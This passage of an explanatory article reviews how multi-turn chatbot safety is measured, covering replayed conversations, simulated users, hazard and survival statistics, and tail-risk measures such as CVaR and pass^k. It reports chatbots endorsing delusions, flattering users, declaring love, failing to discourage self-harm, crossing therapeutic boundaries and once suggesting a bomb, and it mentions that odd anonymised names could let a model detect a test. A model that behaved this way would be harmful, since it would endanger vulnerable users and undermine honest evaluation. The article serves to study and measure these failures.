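All the models endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots had, but part of that improvement is an artefact of the comparison. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet when the researchers ran it again on the same histories, its rate was 36.7%, compared with 85.4% in the original conversations. The researchers had selected these parts of the conversations because the replies were bad, so a second sample from the same model would usually look better. The original conversations may also have included hidden instructions,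 memories of other chats or a different version of GPT-4o. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4's rate of 1.2% with GPT-4o's 36.7% than with the original 85.4%.

Moore and colleagues also tested the effect of a longer history by adding earlier messages from the same conversation. When they added 350 messages, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that did not discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Not all of these replies were dangerous, because the measure counts every reply in the stretch, including those to messages that may not have called for another warning. The comparison is also not perfectly matched, because only conversations with at least 350 earlier messages could count toward the higher figure, and these may have been worse to begin with.

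A longer history could matter only because it contains more bad replies to imitate. The researchers therefore controlled for how often the same behaviour had appeared in earlier replies when they estimated the effect of length. Each additional 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship-forming behaviour, such as declarations of love, by about 6. The same increase lowered discouragement of harm by about 4 points and had no clear effect on sycophancy.

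Like the results of a failure-seeking simulator, these percentages don't estimate how often users encounter such behaviour. The researchers chose people who had come to harm, then selected the parts of their conversations where the chatbot had behaved worst. DelusionEval measures only how a model behaves in such contexts.

The sample is small even for dangerous contexts, where 18 people supplied the stretches and one of them supplied 99. Leaving out any one participant did not reverse the main comparisons between models. But only six people supplied the histories for discouraging self-harm, so that column is weak evidence about users in general.

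### When another model wrote the history

The main limit of replay is that it tests only a single reply from the new model. The old model wrote the chatbot's earlier turns, so the conversation might never have reached that point with the new model, and the user never answers the new reply.

In the headlights conversation, suppose the old model responds encouragingly to the man's story about his brother 50% of the time, and the new model would do so 10% of the time. The man asks for a log only after an encouraging reply, and the new model then writes one in 40% of cases. Replaying the third turn of the old model's conversations with the new model gives a failure rate of 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. In its own conversations, the new model would fail only 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of the time, because the man would seldom ask for a log.

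The error can also go the other way. If the old model were encouraging 10% of the time and the new one 50%, replay would give 4% and the true rate would be 20%. Replaying the second turn would reveal the new model's encouraging replies, but a judge might score each of them only 1 out of 4, as in the original example, and the requests they led to would never appear. The rate that an evaluator wants is

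true failure rate = Σ D_new(h) × P_new(failure | h)

and replay puts D_old in place of D_new.

Williams and colleagues measured how much it matters for ChatGPT that a different model wrote the earlier replies in a replayed conversation. They replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2 and on conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4 itself. The rates of bad outcomes differed by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category, so the mismatch caused smaller errors than the faults in the replay software did. This is reassuring for two successive models from the same company, but it is weaker evidence about delusional spirals, because a spiral depends on what the chatbot has been writing for hours, while a request for hateful content can draw a bad reply almost regardless of what came before.

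Anthropic reported a similar test of its Claude models in December 2025, using conversations that people shared through the feedback button. Anthropic says the test measures whether a newer model can recover from an older model's mistakes, not how it would behave from the start. Recovery is hard because the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. In conversations about mental health, suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for the older Opus 4.1.

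Replayed and simulated conversations produced very different sycophancy results for the same models. With simulated users, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 all scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. In replayed conversations, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had not filtered these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. Still, a model that seldom starts a sycophantic conversation may be poor at getting out of one, which matters for users who switch models in the middle of a long chat.

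### Letting a simulated user continue

To find out where the new reply would have led, an evaluator can have a simulated user continue the conversation after the prefix. From that point on, the history contains the new model's own replies.

This lets the new model influence the course of the conversation again, but it brings back the simulator's faults, such as giving up too easily. Cutting the real conversation early lets the new model shape most of it but leaves a language model to invent most of the user's messages. A later cut keeps more of the real messages, though by then the old model has already influenced where the conversation is going. A simulator that can imitate the man's own messages may be more convincing than one given only a written profile, but neither OpenAI nor Moore and colleagues tested this.

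The evidence is mixed on whether the extra turns are worth simulating. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. They were forecasting average rates across all of ChatGPT, and spirals have little influence on those averages. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) searched for failures instead of estimating rates. It found that methods that adapted to the target model's replies were the most successful, and that later turns always revealed failures that a single turn had missed.

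OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on both replays and conversations with an adversarial simulated user who reacts to the model. The simulated conversations are long and cover mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and OpenAI grades every reply the model gives in them.

### Who can run a replay

Replaying conversations requires access to users' private chats. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it train on their data, automatically removed names and other identifying details, and published only aggregate results. It also excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore cover only the remaining traffic, and people may well prefer temporary chats for the subjects that matter most in safety evaluations.

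For DelusionEval, software replaced the identifying details, and eight researchers then checked the stretches of conversation by hand. The software sometimes inserted invented full names with professional titles, which look odd in an intimate chat and might allow a model to detect the test. Moore and colleagues kept the main test to 20 messages partly because they could not reliably anonymise longer histories, and they did not release the extended ones. Other researchers therefore can't repeat the experiment with 350 extra messages, even though the models did worse with long histories.

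Outsiders are held back more by a lack of recent, representative conversations than by cost. Moore and colleagues estimate that their model runs, including the judging, cost about $3,500. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

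An outside evaluator can therefore get a rough idea of how often common failures occur. Rare mental-health failures are harder to estimate. At GPT-5.4's measured rate, 100,000 conversations would contain only about five replies that reinforce delusions. WildChat may contain even fewer, since people probably confide less when they know strangers will read their chats.

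## Scoring a whole conversation

In a replay, the new model writes one reply and the judge gives it one score. A simulated conversation produces a score for every turn, and an evaluator who wants to compare models or count failures has to reduce that sequence to one result. The usual ways of doing so can disagree. Here are three invented conversations, scored from 1 (harmless) to 10 with the failure threshold at 7:

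- *spike:* 1, 1, 1, 9, 1, 1, 1, 1
- *slow rise:* 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8
- *rise with recovery:* 2, 5, 7, 7, 7, 3, 2, 2

| Measure | Spike | Slow rise | Rise with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Final turn | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Worst turn | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Any-turn failure | yes | yes | yes |
| Time above the threshold (turns scoring 7 or more) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| First failing turn | 4 | 7 | 3 |
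| Recovery (turn from which every score stays below 7) | 5 | never | 6 |

The slow rise has the worst mean score and the worst final turn, and the spike has the worst single turn. The rise with recovery fails earliest and spends the most time above the threshold. All three conversations score the same on any-turn failure.

The right measure depends on the harm. If the failing reply contains a dangerous dose, as in the self-treatment study, a later safe reply doesn't undo the failure. If the chatbot encourages a delusion, three such turns may do more damage than one, so time above the threshold matters more. The final turn shows how the conversation ended, but a sensible last reply can hide earlier failures. Recovery describes only the chatbot's replies, and the user may still believe the earlier ones.

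Evaluators can also combine measures. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two models that handle both images and text to resist harmful requests spread over several turns. The training reward for a conversation was λ times the score of its worst turn plus (1 − λ) times its mean score. For the three conversations above, this formula ranks the slow rise worst when λ is below about 0.71 and the spike worst when λ is higher.

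Their results show the same kind of disagreement in real models. The smaller trained model ended on an unsafe reply less often than the larger one (2.55% of conversations against 3.37%), but more of its conversations contained an unsafe reply somewhere (32.18% against 28.21%). A developer could call either model safer, depending on which measure they used. For their main safety measure, Hu and colleagues required a mean score of at least 2.8 on a scale from −3 to 3. A ten-turn conversation with nine perfect replies and one scoring 1 would just pass, although they count a score of 1 as a failure elsewhere.

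### Time until the first failure

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long an event takes to happen. Medical researchers often use it to study deaths, but *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* explains that the event can be anything that either happens or doesn't, such as a relapse. Here, the event is a conversation's first failing reply.

The hazard at turn t, written hₜ, is the probability that a conversation first fails at that turn, given that it has not failed before. To get through T turns safely, a conversation has to survive each of them, so

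probability of failure by turn T = 1 − ∏ (1 − hₜ), for t = 1 to T

In the self-treatment study, the hazards at the three turns were about 26%, 54% and 17%. The formula gives 1 − 0.74 × 0.46 × 0.83, or about 72%, which matches the any-turn failure rate.

A cruder method is to add up the share of failing replies at each turn, and *TRACE* (2026) uses this sum as an upper limit on the any-turn failure rate. The limit always holds, but it can be far too high when the same conversations fail repeatedly. In the earlier example of System B, 2% of replies failed at each of the last five turns, which adds up to 10%, but the true any-turn rate was 2% because the same 20 conversations failed every time. The hazard avoids this double counting because it excludes conversations that have already failed.

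### A Kaplan-Meier estimate

Statisticians call a conversation censored if it ends before any failure is observed. The evaluator knows that it was safe through its last turn, but not whether it would have failed had it continued. In 1958, Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method for handling censored data.

Suppose an evaluator runs ten conversations with a limit of eight turns. One fails at turn 2, two at turn 4 and one at turn 7. Two users stop writing after turn 3 and one after turn 5. The other three conversations reach the limit without failing. The estimate changes only at turns where something fails:

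| Turn | Conversations still at risk | First failures | Estimated hazard | Estimated share still without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 1/10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 2/7 | 0.90 × 5/7 = 0.64 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.64 × 3/4 = 0.48 |

Seven conversations are at risk at turn 4, because one has failed and two users have left. The estimated probability of failure by turn 8 is 52%. Counting the failures directly gives 4 out of 10, or 40%, but this treats the three users who left by turn 8 as if they had stayed and been safe. Dropping those three users gives 4 out of 7, or 57%, but discards their safe turns.

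The 52% estimates the share of conversations that would fail if everyone kept talking for eight turns. An evaluator needs that figure to compare two models whose test conversations ended at different lengths. But if these were real users who left, 40% of their conversations failed, and that is the rate to multiply by the number of conversations to estimate total failures.

### Why the hazard changes

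The simplest assumption is that the hazard stays the same at every turn. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* compares this to radioactive decay, where an atom is equally likely to decay at any moment. A constant hazard would let an evaluator measure it in a short test and extrapolate to conversations of any length.

Extrapolating from short tests to longer conversations is unsafe if the hazard changes during a conversation. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% at the first turn and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every turn after it. The average hazard over a ten-turn test would be 0.55%. An evaluator who assumed the hazard stayed at that level would predict that 42% of conversations fail by turn 100, when more than 99% would actually fail.

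The hazard can also fall even when no conversation is getting safer. Suppose 10% of conversations have a hazard of 20% per turn and the rest have a hazard of 0.1%. The overall hazard starts at about 2.1% but falls to 0.13% by turn 20, because nearly all the high-hazard conversations have already failed. If we assumed the hazard stayed at its first-turn value, we would predict that 88% of conversations fail by turn 100, but only 19% do. Toby Ord had proposed a constant hazard for AI agents working on long tasks, but in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he now concludes that the hazard probably declines as a task continues.

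Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, measured how the hazard changes from step to step in 84,540 runs of a marshmallow test for language models. At each of 20 steps, a model could take one reward and stop, or wait to receive two at the end. About 6% of runs stopped at the first step. If the hazard had stayed at that level, 72% would have stopped by the last step, but only about 17% did. The pattern also differed between models. GPT-4o mini had a nearly flat hazard, DeepSeek-3.1 stopped mostly at the start, and Llama-3.1-8B had two peaks, one of them late. The result shows that one model's hazard curve can't be used for another, although taking a marshmallow is not itself a safety failure.

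*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studies conversations closer to ordinary chat. Nine models answered exam-style questions and then received up to eight follow-ups meant to talk them out of their answers, such as appeals to expert opinion or rude remarks. The analysis includes only conversations that began with a correct answer, 36,951 turns in all, and treats the first wrong answer as the event. The hazard rose sharply when a user's message differed greatly in meaning from the one before it, and the size of this effect changed over the course of the conversation.

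Li and colleagues also found that a larger total change in meaning over a conversation seemed to protect against failure, and they suggest that models adapt. At least part of this has a simpler explanation, because one of their two main statistical models uses whole-conversation totals, and a conversation that goes longer without failing has more time to build up a large total.

They then turned the analysis into a warning system and tested it on 140 more conversations, 88 of which failed. The system warned before 76% of the failures, typically two turns ahead, and gave a false alarm in 19% of the conversations that never failed. Most alarms were therefore correct. But if only 1 conversation in 1,000 failed, the same system would give about 250 false alarms for every correct one.

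### Users who leave because of the chatbot

The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that conversations which end early would have gone on to fail as often as those that continue. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes how this goes wrong in medicine. Patients whose treatment isn't working are more likely to move to another hospital, so the study loses track of people who were about to stop taking the drug.

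Chatbot users also leave for reasons related to the risk of failure, which can bias the estimated hazard in either direction. Suppose 100 conversations have reached turn 5 without a failure. In 50 of them the chatbot has begun to flatter the user, and 40% of these would fail at the next turn. In the other 50 it has not, and none would fail. The true hazard at turn 6 is 20%. If 40 of the flattered users leave because the flattery unsettles them, 60 conversations remain and about 4 fail, so the estimated hazard is 7%. If instead 40 of the unflattered users leave because they wanted more agreement, 20 of the remaining 60 fail, and the estimate is 33%.

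One remedy is to give more weight to conversations that continue despite a high chance of ending. In the first case, only 1 in 5 flattered users stayed, so each one who stayed counts five times. The 4 failures then count as 20 out of a weighted total of 100, which brings the estimate back to 20%. This works only if the evaluator recorded whatever made people leave and some users of each kind stayed.

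Simulated users can cause the same problem if they stop when they get what they want or give up. A target model can also cause it by ending the conversation itself, as Claude Opus 4.1 did in the scripted test of escalating delusions. Running every conversation to a fixed length avoids the problem where the model allows it, although a real user might have left much earlier.

### Stopping at the first failure

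Many tests end a conversation as soon as it fails, which saves money and doesn't affect the any-turn failure rate or the hazard, but does distort averages. If the three invented conversations had stopped at their first failing turns, the mean would rise from 2.0 to 3.0 for the spike, fall from 4.5 to 4.0 for the slow rise, and rise from 4.4 to 4.7 for the rise with recovery, which would then have the worst mean of the three. All three would end on a failing reply, so the evaluator could not tell that two of them recovered. A test that stops at the first failure could never have found the recovery type among SIM-VAIL's four types of conversation.

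Stopping each conversation at its first unsafe reply also changes what the average for each turn means, because later turns then include only conversations that have not failed yet. Jamil and Schmitt measured a third-turn rate of 53.1%, which would have been about 17% if they had stopped this way.

Two recent tests of mental-health conversations stop at the first failure. In Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, simulated patients press a chatbot for up to 20 turns to cross a professional boundary, for example by promising that they will definitely be fine. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Support Crosses the Line*, test whether models keep to Chinese professional ethics for up to 15 turns. Both report the average turn of the first failure, counting only the conversations that failed. The last column below also includes the conversations that never failed,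 entered at the turn limit:

| Model | Turn limit | Conversations that failed | Mean first failing turn, failures only | Mean with the others entered at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 20 | 78% | 8.7 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 86% | 9.8 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 20 | 98% | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 31% | 4.3 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15 | 72% | 4.3 | 7.4 |

Counting only failed conversations makes Grok-3 look the quickest to fail of the first three models, although it failed least often. It also makes GPT-5.5 and Llama-3.3-70B look equal, although Llama failed more than twice as often.

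The timing of failures provides information that the failure rate doesn't. Cheng and colleagues compared patients who followed a planned escalation with patients who adapted to the chatbot's last reply. The failure rates were almost the same, at 87% and 88%, but the first failure came at turn 9.2 on average with the planned escalation and at turn 4.6 with the adaptive patients. The hazard therefore depends on the kind of user as well as the model. A three-turn test would have missed most of the failures with the planned escalation.

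### What a judge can see in one reply

All these measures depend on the turn scores, and a judge that reads one reply at a time can score every turn too low. In the headlights conversation, the third reply is a table with a column for what each flash meant. A judge that hasn't read the earlier messages could mistake it for a hobby template.

Some evaluators deliberately withhold earlier turns from the judge. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), the judge received a description of the user's situation but not the earlier turns, so that its judgment of those turns would not affect its score for the current one. Weilnhammer and colleagues scored SIM-VAIL's turns separately for a similar reason. If the judge had reread the growing conversation each time, a rising score would not clearly have meant that the chatbot's latest reply was worse. They acknowledge that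 such scores can't show how earlier messages change the meaning of a reply.

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) show in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* how much a reader can miss without adding up the signs. With three mental-health support workers, they wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either in one message at the end or spread through the conversation. No single sign amounted to a crisis, but together they called for a response. When the signs came in one message, four of the six models tested (Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) responded as the support workers thought they should in 26% to 59% of conversations. When the signs were spread out, these models did so in only 3% to 6%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better, at 68% to 97% and 59%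 to 87%.

These failures are mostly omissions, such as answering a question about dinner and nothing else. A judge that saw only the last exchange would have little reason to mark that answer down. The judge is usually a language model too, so it could miss the pattern even with the full history. People also miss such patterns. Peart and colleagues cite six British reviews of domestic homicides in which practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered the earlier assessments together.

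Some harms are hard to see even with the context. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), trained annotators disagreed most about replies that sounded professional but let a false belief stand, shifted blame onto the client, or gently undermined the client's grasp of reality. Scoring each reply with the conversation up to that point is probably the best compromise, though it takes more work because the judge has to reread the early messages at every turn.

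### Finding the turns responsible

A whole-conversation score can show that a conversation went wrong without showing where. The cause may lie earlier than the first failing turn. To find it, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, replace all or part of one user message with something neutral, keep the user's other messages the same, and have the target model write its replies again. If the score for unsafe behaviour, which runs from 0 to 1, drops by at least 0.40, they count this as strong evidence that the replaced text led to the failure. In the headlights conversation, they might replace the message about the dead brother and see whether the model still draws up the log.

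Doing this for every message is slow, so they trained a smaller model to predict which messages matter. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a method finds most of the responsible turns and flags few others. The trained model scored 63.6, compared with 39.5 for a language model acting as a safety judge and 35.6 for the model that had written the unsafe reply. The two language models almost always flagged at least one turn. In conversations with no responsible turn on record, the safety judge still flagged one 94.7% of the time, compared with 28.7% for the trained model.

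Two people also marked the essential turns without seeing the trained model's choices. In the 117 conversations that both considered at least partly unsafe, the model's selection overlapped with both people's choices 99.1% of the time, compared with 34.8% for a random selection. The researchers then deleted the 15% of the user's words that the model ranked highest and reran the conversations. Among conversations that also ended unsafely when rerun without any deletion, this made 84.3% of the final replies safe. Of the 182 test conversations, one judge found that 99 ended unsafely again without deletion, and another found 51, so a single safe rerun is weak evidence that the deleted words caused the unsafe reply.

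Replacing one passage at a time also fails to identify a cause when either of two messages would have been enough to produce the failure, because the remaining message still produces it. This may be one reason why 579 of the 1,217 unsafe conversations in the dataset had no passage that passed the test. Another is that some of them were not clearly unsafe, since both annotators confirmed the unsafe outcome in only 41.9% of the held-out cases of this kind.

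The conversations were mostly synthetic, the target models were small, and rewording the user's messages lowered the trained model's F1 from 61.9 to 46.9. Subramanian and colleagues also assign responsibility only to the user's messages. That suits attacks, where the user steers the chatbot towards a harmful answer. But in Allan Brooks's conversation, Helen Toner located the turning point in ChatGPT's replies, which this method uses as context but cannot identify as the cause.

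## Statistics for the worst conversations

Once each conversation has a single score, such as that of its worst turn, an evaluator still has to summarise the whole set. In an invented test of 100 conversations on the scale from 1 to 10, 95 score 1, three score 5 and two score 9. Write X for the score of a conversation picked at random. The main summaries are then:

| Statistic | Definition | Value |
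|---|---|---|
| Mean | sum of the scores / number of conversations | 1.28 |
| Tail probability at 7 | P(X ≥ 7) | 2% |
| 95th percentile | smallest score x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ 0.95 | 1 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 5% | average score of the worst 5% | 6.6 |
| Maximum | highest score in the test | 9 |

The 95th percentile is 1, the best possible score, even though two conversations failed. A percentile (or quantile, when written as a share such as 0.95) is the score at one position in the ranking, and here the 95th percentile's position is just before the bad conversations begin. The 96th percentile is 5 and the 99th is 9. In general, the 95th percentile reaches the failure threshold only if more than 5% of conversations fail, so evaluators can't use it to detect rarer failures.

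CVaR avoids this by averaging over everything beyond the chosen position. If Q(u) is the quantile at share u, the CVaR of the worst share α is

CVaR(α) = (1/α) × ∫ Q(u) du, for u from 1 − α to 1

The mean of the worst 5% of scores (α = 0.05) is (9 + 9 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 5 = 6.6. The common shortcut of averaging all scores at or above the 95th percentile would give 1.28 here. The 95th percentile is 1 and every conversation scores at least 1, so the shortcut averages all of them.

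CVaR can also obscure whether any conversation failed. Five conversations scoring 6.6 each would give the same value, although none would be a failure. If 1 conversation in 100,000 scored 9 and the rest scored 1, the worst-5% average would be only 1.0016, because nearly all of the worst 5% would be harmless. The tail probability would include that failure, but it counts a 7 and a 10 the same. An evaluator therefore needs both the tail probability, to measure how often conversations fail, and the average score of the failures, to measure how bad they are.

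Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, write the mean, the percentiles and CVaR as versions of one formula:

risk = ∫ ψ(u) × Q(u) du, for u from 0 to 1

The choice of statistic determines how much the worst conversations count. The weights ψ(u) set how much each position in the ranking counts, and they add up to 1. Equal weights give the mean. Putting all the weight on one position gives a percentile, called value at risk in finance. Spreading the weight evenly over the worst 5% gives CVaR.

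### Why the maximum keeps rising

The maximum depends on the size of the test as well as on the model. If conversations fail with probability p, independently of one another, then

P(at least one failure in n conversations) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A developer could improve its model's worst result by testing less, because a smaller test is less likely to include a failure. If each conversation has a 2% chance of failing, ten conversations have an 18% chance of including at least one failure, and 100 have an 87% chance. SIM-VAIL ran 90 conversations per model and Transluce ran about 650. If the chance of failure were 1 in 500 per conversation, a test of SIM-VAIL's size would have a 16% chance of including a failure, and a test of Transluce's size would have a 73% chance.

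Fixing the number of attempts makes the comparison fair. The worst-of-k score is the expected highest harm score among k conversations. If the shares in the invented test were the true probabilities, the score would be 1.28 for k = 1, about 3.3 for k = 10 and about 8.4 for k = 100. An evaluator who has run n conversations, with n larger than k, can estimate it by averaging the highest scores from all possible groups of k conversations.

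A worst-of-k result depends on k, so it means little unless k is reported. Its meaning also depends on whether the k conversations come from k different users or from one user who tries k times.

### Bad luck and bad exposure

In System C, every user faces a 1% risk of failure in each conversation. In System D, 1% of users meet a failure every time and the rest never do. Both systems fail in 1% of conversations. For 1,000 users with 20 conversations each, the expected results are:

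| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Failing conversations | 200 | 200 |
| Users harmed at least once | 182 | 10 |
| Users harmed at least twice | 17 | 10 |
| Users harmed all 20 times | 0 | 10 |

In C, 18% of users have a bad outcome by chance at some point, usually once. In D, 1% of users have something about them that the system handles badly, which puts all their conversations at risk.

A test with one conversation per user can't tell these systems apart, because it would find about ten failures among 1,000 users in either case. Two conversations per user are enough in principle. If pᵢ is the failure probability for user i, then

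P(a conversation fails) = mean of pᵢ

P(two conversations with the same user both fail) = mean of pᵢ²

variance of pᵢ across users = P(both fail) − P(one fails)²

Both conversations fail for 0.01% of users in System C and 1% of users in System D. The System C figure is 1% squared, so the variance there is zero.

When the total number of conversations is fixed, more conversations per user means fewer users. With 1,000 conversations, an evaluator could talk to 500 users twice each. System D would then fail about five users both times, and System C would almost certainly fail no users both times. Running 20 conversations with each of 50 users would be worse, because there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 would be among D's vulnerable 1%. With simulated users, a repeat is a new run of the same profile. Two real people who fit one profile may still face different risks, and more runs would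 not reveal the difference.

The Gini coefficient, which economists usually apply to income, measures how unevenly people share something. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Zollo and colleagues apply it to the losses that a language model's errors cause. For failures per user, Systems C and D both score 0.99 after each user has had one conversation, because 1% of users have all the failures. After 20 conversations each, C still scores 0.83, although all its users face the same risk. A high Gini coefficient can therefore come from chance alone, especially when failures are rare and users have few conversations.

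In their experiment, Zollo and colleagues looked for an instruction that would make a model summarise patients' questions with similar quality, setting a limit of 0.33 on the Gini coefficient. The instruction that met the limit gave somewhat worse summaries on average than the best instruction chosen without it. They measured how evenly quality was spread across questions rather than patients, so one patient could still get poor summaries every time.

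### All k attempts

In *τ-bench*, the customer service benchmark that later studies repeated with human customers, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure of how reliably an agent succeeds. Programmers had long used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works, which makes sense when a program can check the attempts and keep a good one. A customer gets only one attempt, so Yao and colleagues defined pass^k as the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

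C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With six successes in eight attempts, for example, the estimate for k = 2 is 15/28, or 54%.

GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. If GPT-4o had always solved some tasks and never solved the others, pass^8 would have been 61%. The actual result lies between these, so some tasks were much harder than others, and results also varied a good deal between attempts at the same task. Yao and colleagues ran the agent at its least random setting and the simulated customer at a more random one, so much of the variation within tasks probably came from the customer's wording.

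In safety evaluations, a success is a conversation without a failure, so 1 − pass^k is the share of users harmed at least once in k conversations. A system scores better on this measure when its harm is concentrated in fewer users. Over 20 conversations, System C has a pass^20 of 82% and System D has 99%, so D looks better even though it fails ten of its users in every conversation. Evaluators should look at the results for each user or profile before averaging them.

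*CAST* (2026) still reports the measure for τ-bench and for τ-trait, an extension that gives the simulated customers different personas and adds telehealth tasks. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the tasks to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing the rate of success on all three attempts by the average success rate. This ratio equals 1 for an agent that always fails on half of the tasks and always succeeds on the rest, so a safety evaluator would have to report the average as well. The ratio also depends on ability. If attempts are independent, an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.81, while one with a 50% chance scores 0.25.

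### Worst replies and lost conversations

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and scoring criteria from 262 physicians. Its worst-at-k score is the expected lowest score when a model answers the same conversation k times. Higher scores are better. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.60, compared with 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. According to a survey of medical models, *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), worst-case performance is lower by a third. If that holds for o3, its worst-case score would be around 0.40, still above GPT-4o's average, so o3 would have improved on both average and worst-case scores.

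Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran repeated trials to study why models do worse when a user explains a task bit by bit. They split 600 instructions for tasks such as coding, maths and summarising into small pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each format, for more than 200,000 conversations. Average performance was 39% lower when models received the instruction one piece at a time than when they received it all at once.

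Each instruction's ten scores give two figures. Aptitude is the 90th percentile, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. With the same instruction, a model's good runs scored about 50 points out of 100 higher than its bad ones. A gap of around 30 points remained even with both the model and the simulated user at the least random setting.

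Laban and colleagues conclude that models lose little ability but a lot of reliability in conversation. Part of this contrast comes from the choice of percentiles. Four of the six tasks score each answer as either right (100) or wrong (0). On those tasks, a model that drops from ten correct runs out of ten to four keeps an aptitude of 100, while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Eight correct runs out of ten would give the same unreliability as five. The large gaps between runs are real, but separating the loss into aptitude and unreliability exaggerates how much of it is due to chance variation between runs.

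Ten runs are also far too few for rare harms. *SeDT* (2026) reuses the two measures to study how to make models more reliable in conversation, where failures are common enough to appear in ten runs.

### Choosing an instruction by its tail

Prompt Risk Control is mainly a method for choosing the instructions that a developer puts in front of every user's message. The developer picks a harm measure, a statistic such as the 92.5th percentile, and a limit. The method uses the test scores to calculate a curve that lies above the true quantile function Q with high probability. Replacing Q with this curve in the formula for risk gives an upper bound on the statistic, and the method keeps only the instructions whose bound is within the limit.

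In one experiment, Zollo and colleagues tested 20 instructions for a chatbot on 3,500 messages. They required that, with 95% confidence, at least 92.5% of replies score no more than 0.05 for toxicity. The instruction with the highest average helpfulness, which told the chatbot to provide accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, did not meet this requirement. Asked about sabotaging a roller coaster, the chatbot suggested a bomb, and that reply was at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity for this instruction. Among the instructions that met the requirement, the one with the highest average helpfulness asked for positivity and kindness. With that instruction, the chatbot refused the same question.

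This shows that the best choice by the mean can differ from the best choice by the tail, but the limit leaves the most toxic 7.5% of replies unconstrained. A bound on CVaR would cover them. The experiment also scored single replies, so to bound the risk of spirals, a developer would have to use one score per conversation.

The guarantee holds only if the test messages come from the same population as the messages in deployment, which is rarely true of simulated users. Zollo and colleagues offer a correction for cases where the mix of messages differs but the harm from any given message stays the same. They tried it on messages that people had written to provoke bad replies. The uncorrected bound on median toxicity was 0.00078, below the actual value of 0.00083. The corrected bound held, but at 0.01541 it was nearly 19 times the actual value.

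Later researchers have worked on bounds that overestimate risk less. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares three ways of keeping percentiles and CVaR within a limit. The least conservative still met the target and needed fewer attempts to produce an acceptable reply. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) also identifies overestimated risk as the weakness of the earlier approach.

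### The case for the mean

A mean is more stable than a tail statistic because it uses every score equally. Suppose a judge mistakenly gives one of the two 9s in the invented test a score of 1. The mean falls from 1.28 to 1.20, while the worst-5% average falls from 6.6 to 5.0, a change 20 times as large. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) contains a proof that it can't be larger than that:

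change in CVaR(α) ≤ (1/α) × W₁

W₁ is the smallest average change in score that turns one set of scores into the other, in this case 0.08. For the worst 1%, the factor would be 100.

A mean also costs less to estimate because it needs no repeated runs. Laban and colleagues point out that running every instruction ten times made their experiment ten times as expensive, although they estimate the total at only about $5,000. And when harms can be added together, the mean tracks the total, so a developer who can fix only one of System C and System D should choose the fix that prevents more failures, regardless of whom those failures affect.

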